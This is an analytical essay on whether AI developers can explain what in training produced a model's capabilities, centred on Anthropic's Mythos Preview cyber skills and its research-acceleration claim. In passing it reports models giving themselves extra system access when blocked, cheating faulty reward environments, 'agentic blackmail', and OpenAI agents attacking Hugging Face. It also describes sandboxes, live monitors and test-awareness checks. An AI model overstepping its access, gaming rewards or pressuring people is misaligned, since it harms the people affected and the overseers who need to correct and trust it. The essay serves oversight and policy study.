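The evidence line also shows a gap in the argument, because the experiment used small models but the claim is about a large one. The developer can leave this gap open if it says so. "Not tested" is an acceptable entry on any line, and an auditor should prefer it to a confident guess.

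### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's cyber skills

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills, and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

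There is good evidence for the capability itself. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits (attacks that use a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. But almost every successful run used the same two flaws, according to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

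Carlini and colleagues also addressed two alternative explanations. They used the same simple setup as in their earlier searches for flaws, so better tools probably don't explain the result. They had the model look for flaws that nobody had reported, and it found one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The model can't have memorised a report that didn't exist, though it may have trained on reports of similar flaws.

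AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since confirmed in its own tests that Mythos Preview was a step up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also reports results on two benchmarks developed by academics. On one, Mythos Preview took full control of the targeted program for 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model did so for any flaw in the same setup. On the other, it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

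All of these tests compare finished models, so they can't show what in training caused the differences between them. The causal claim is also vague, because it could mean either that general improvements contributed to the cyber skills or that they would be enough to produce such skills in any model. The second claim would give other developers much more reason to worry.

The phrase "did not explicitly train" leaves open another explanation, that training taught hacking by accident. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it checks its reinforcement learning environments for rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It fixed numerous problems but still trained on some faulty environments that the check had missed. When blocked during training, the model sometimes gave itself more access to the system it was running on. If such episodes earned high rewards, the model may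 have been practising some of the skills it later used in exploits. But the workarounds may also have been simple, and made the model more willing to break restrictions without making it much better at doing so.

Claude Opus 5, a later model that Anthropic says it avoided training on cyber tasks, provides some indirect evidence. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of cases in one of Anthropic's tests, and Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, found them in 80%. But Opus 5 produced working exploits for only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. This supports the idea that skill at finding flaws comes with general ability, but suggests that skill at exploiting them may need more than that.

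SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the weaker exploits as a deliberate outcome of leaving out offensive cyber training. If that's right, we need to know why Mythos Preview was so good at exploits when Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for them either. "Not explicitly training" a skill may be a looser standard than avoiding all training that could teach it. Size is another possible explanation, and thezvi suspects in *Claude Opus 5* that it matters. The comparison is also with Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, and the two may have been trained differently.

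Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two developers reaching the same level would fit the claim about general improvements, but only if OpenAI hadn't trained its model on cyber tasks.

Anthropic could test its claim in several ways:

- **Search the training data and reinforcement learning tasks for security work.** A large amount of it would undermine the claim, even if nobody had added it to teach hacking.
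- **Test saved checkpoints for coding and for exploits.** If exploit scores rose only during a stage in which the model often broke restrictions, general improvements would be a poor explanation.
- **Repeat the reinforcement learning with the faulty environments repaired.** If coding scores stayed the same and exploit scores fell sharply, the claim would be wrong as a full account. If both stayed the same, the main rival would be gone.

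ITPro reports that Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber performance of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. Comparing results with and without those efforts, from the same starting checkpoint, would show how far cyber skill can be separated from coding skill.

Carlini and colleagues couldn't publish most of the flaws, because attackers would have used them, so they published hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one character of the document gives a different code. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can check that it matches its hash. A developer explaining why a capability appeared could do the same with a prediction or a set of training logs. A matching hash would prove that nobody had altered the document since the hash was published, though not that its contents were true.

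### Anthropic's account of the jump in general capability

Anthropic's other claim about Mythos Preview was directly relevant to a safety decision. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that automate AI research. One way to cross it is to roughly double the pace of AI progress, but the doubling counts only if AI caused it. Anthropic says that hiring more people or buying more chips could also trigger a threshold based on pace alone.

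To measure the pace, Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model and fitted two straight lines to the scores over time. If scores rose by 10 points a year before some date and 20 points a year after it, the slope ratio would be 2. For the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which date separated the two lines. Progress had therefore sped up by about the threshold amount or considerably more, and the decision depended partly on what had caused the speedup.

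Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that AI assistance hadn't caused a doubling. They concern different models:

| Reason | Model it concerns | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews confirmed that people made the advances without significant help from AI | Earlier models | That AI wasn't the cause of the jump, if the interviews are reliable |
| The slope looks backward and the threshold looks forward | Earlier models | That any AI help came from models other than Mythos Preview, but not that there was none |
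| Staff are about four times as productive with the new model, which is too little to double progress | Mythos Preview | How much it may speed up work on its successors |
| Early claims that the model had made major discoveries shrank on inspection | Mythos Preview | That staff at first overestimated its contributions |

So only the interviews are direct evidence about the cause of the jump. Anthropic acknowledges that they are its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the advances are secret. Researchers may also not remember how much code or data an earlier model produced for them, and they have some reason to play down how much the model contributed to their own discovery. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail. The section on external testing describes how they tested the model, but doesn't include any reviewer's conclusion about where the gains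 came from.

The productivity argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. One simple way to express this is

$$\text{progress multiplier} = u^{e}$$

where $u$ is the gain in productivity and $e$ is the elasticity, which is below 1 because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic says that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40. On this formula, that makes $e$ about 0.19, so a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. But if $e$ were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would be enough to double it. Anthropic refers to its best estimates of the elasticity without giving them, so nobody outside can check this step.

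Anthropic also reasons that if its measurement shows no overall acceleration, AI probably isn't causing any. This inference usually holds, but it could fail if human research were slowing down while AI made up the difference.

A list of the main advances would make the claim much easier to check, even if it left out their names. For each advance, Anthropic could give a reviewer the date of the idea and the logs of how the team had used AI, and the reviewer could publish a yes or no on whether people had done the essential work. Training small models with and without each advance would also show whether the advances were large enough to explain the jump. If they explained only a third of it, the interviews would leave the rest unexplained.

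Future models will provide some evidence, but it will be hard to interpret. A single human discovery should raise the scores once, and then progress should return to its old rate. AI assistance that keeps improving should keep speeding up progress, but so would a series of human discoveries. Anthropic says it will keep watching the trend.

In fairness to Anthropic, it decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, so a particular official is responsible for that judgement. The interviews were not the main reason. Anthropic also says it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

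Causal claims can also appear in passing. The *Alignment Risk Update* says Anthropic believes that behaviour learned in pretraining, and not sufficiently reduced afterwards, is "the root cause of agentic blackmail in Claude models". The passage accurately presents this as a belief but gives no evidence for it, so an auditor would have to leave most lines of the form blank.

### The form completed for a small model

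The small arithmetic models described earlier show what a well-supported account looks like. Lee and colleagues found that single-operation facts, such as "88 * 2 = 176", helped a model solve problems with several steps. The form might read:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Solves problems that require adding and then multiplying, on a test of 200 |
| Date | Solved 17 at the checkpoint where the experiment began, and 174 at a later checkpoint of the original run |
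| Cause | Single-operation facts, compared with an equal amount of randomly chosen text |
| Standard | Contributing cause, under this recipe and from this checkpoint |
| Evidence | 126 problems solved after removing the facts and 148 after random removal, with three seeds each |
| Alternatives | Less training text: excluded by the random removal. Memorised answers: unlikely, since the training data had no problems of this type. A peculiarity of the original run: not excluded |
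| Prediction | In new runs with other starting weights, removing the facts will do more damage than random removal |
| Withheld | The authors should list any data or checkpoints that others can't obtain |
| Answerable | The named authors |

The claim covers only a difference of 22 problems out of 200 between branches of a single run. Removing the worked examples had a much larger effect but would support a weaker claim, because the author would have to write on the form's alternatives line that the model may have lost only its familiarity with the test's format.

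### What a legal duty might cover

A law could require a developer to do any of three things:

- **Report a capability**, by saying what the model can do.
- **Assess its risk**, by saying what harm it could cause and which safeguards would prevent that.
- **Explain its origin**, by saying what in training produced it.

A developer can do the first two without knowing anything about the third. Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview include long reports of the first two kinds and a few sentences of the third.

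OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company responds to duties of the second kind. It covers models under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and describes OpenAI's processes for assessing and reducing the risks that these laws call systemic or catastrophic. It is OpenAI's description of its own compliance, so it can't settle what either law requires.

A duty to analyse the root cause of an incident may be satisfied by an account that never mentions how the model got its abilities. In the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, "root cause" could mean the security gap that let the agents reach the internet, the test that gave them a reason to attack, or the rewards that had taught them to behave this way. An investigator could find the first two from network records and transcripts. Only the third explains something about training, and METR wanted future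 investigations to include that kind of explanation.

The same distinction applies to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anyone who says one of them requires a causal account should be able to point to a clause that calls for an explanation of what in training produced a capability. A clause about reporting incidents or assessing risks isn't enough.

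### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending them to training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power.

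The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should:

- clean up their training tasks and avoid rewarding models for cheating;
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which a run is blocked;
- stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions;
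- strengthen the sandboxes that contain models, using checkpoints from the run itself to look for gaps;
- monitor agents live, with a system that can automatically pause a run.

The causal claims these guidelines rely on are about safeguards. OpenAI assumes, for example, that a model rewarded less often for cheating will misbehave less. A safety case should include evidence for that, which a developer could get by rerunning training with different rewards, but it doesn't need to explain why the model can hack in the first place. To show that a sandbox will hold, a developer needs to know how good the model is at escaping, and can find out by having it try.

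An explanation would help a developer with one decision, whether to continue a training run. That decision is about a model that doesn't exist yet, and tests on today's checkpoint may not apply to next week's. If the developer knew which tasks were improving the model's hacking, it could predict whether the planned training would make the model too capable for the sandbox to contain. Without that knowledge, it has to test often and leave a wide safety margin.

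OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would make incident investigations more reliable. Tracing a behaviour to its origin would also require the rewards and checkpoints. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was reviewing at each stage whether its protections were enough for the model's capabilities and access.

### Can safety decisions do without causes?

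Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Trials and experience had shown what it did and what dose was dangerous. On this view, developers and regulators should treat AI models the same way, by testing what a model can do, setting thresholds and restricting any model that crosses them.

Developers already make decisions like this. OpenAI imposed its strictest security on work with its Astra models because it had determined that they might have a critical level of cyber capability. It did so before it was sure that they had the capability or knew where it came from. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview likewise depended on what the model could do, and would have been just as sensible if the cyber skills had come from training on undisclosed hacking manuals.

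OpenAI has since proposed common rules of this kind. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably, before building more powerful systems. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as part of a common measure. Applying such a limit would be quick and wouldn't require explaining a capability, whereas a causal investigation could take months and still be inconclusive.

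The comparison with medicine has a weakness, though. A trial on one batch of aspirin applies to the next because every tablet contains the same molecule, but a developer may change the data, size and rewards between models. Tests can support restrictions on the model that was tested, but they are much less useful for three other purposes.

The first is preventing a capability or habit from coming back. Testing each new OpenAI model for mentions of goblins would have detected that habit every time but would not have stopped it.

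Forecasting also depends on knowing the causes. If general improvements in coding are enough to produce Mythos Preview's cyber skills, every developer that builds a strong coding model should expect them, and leaving security data out of training won't prevent them. If rewards for breaking out of faulty environments played a large part, repairing the environments should weaken the skills in the next model. Mythos Preview's test scores fit both explanations, so a regulator can't use them to decide which to prepare for.

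The third purpose is assigning fault. If a developer released a model that it knew to be dangerous, a court could hold the developer responsible without asking how the danger arose. But if the developer is accused of training the model carelessly, someone has to show that the careless act contributed to the harm. Under the NESS test, showing this doesn't require a full list of causes.

Each side of this dispute is right about a different decision. A developer that wants to restrict a model shouldn't have to explain it first, because a mistaken restriction wastes money and time while a mistaken release may cause irreversible harm. A developer should have to support a causal claim more strongly when it uses the claim to justify taking fewer precautions. Anthropic's claim that people, not AI, produced the jump in capability partly served this purpose, since the same jump would have counted towards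 its threshold if AI had caused it. An auditor with time to check only one of Anthropic's two accounts should check that one.
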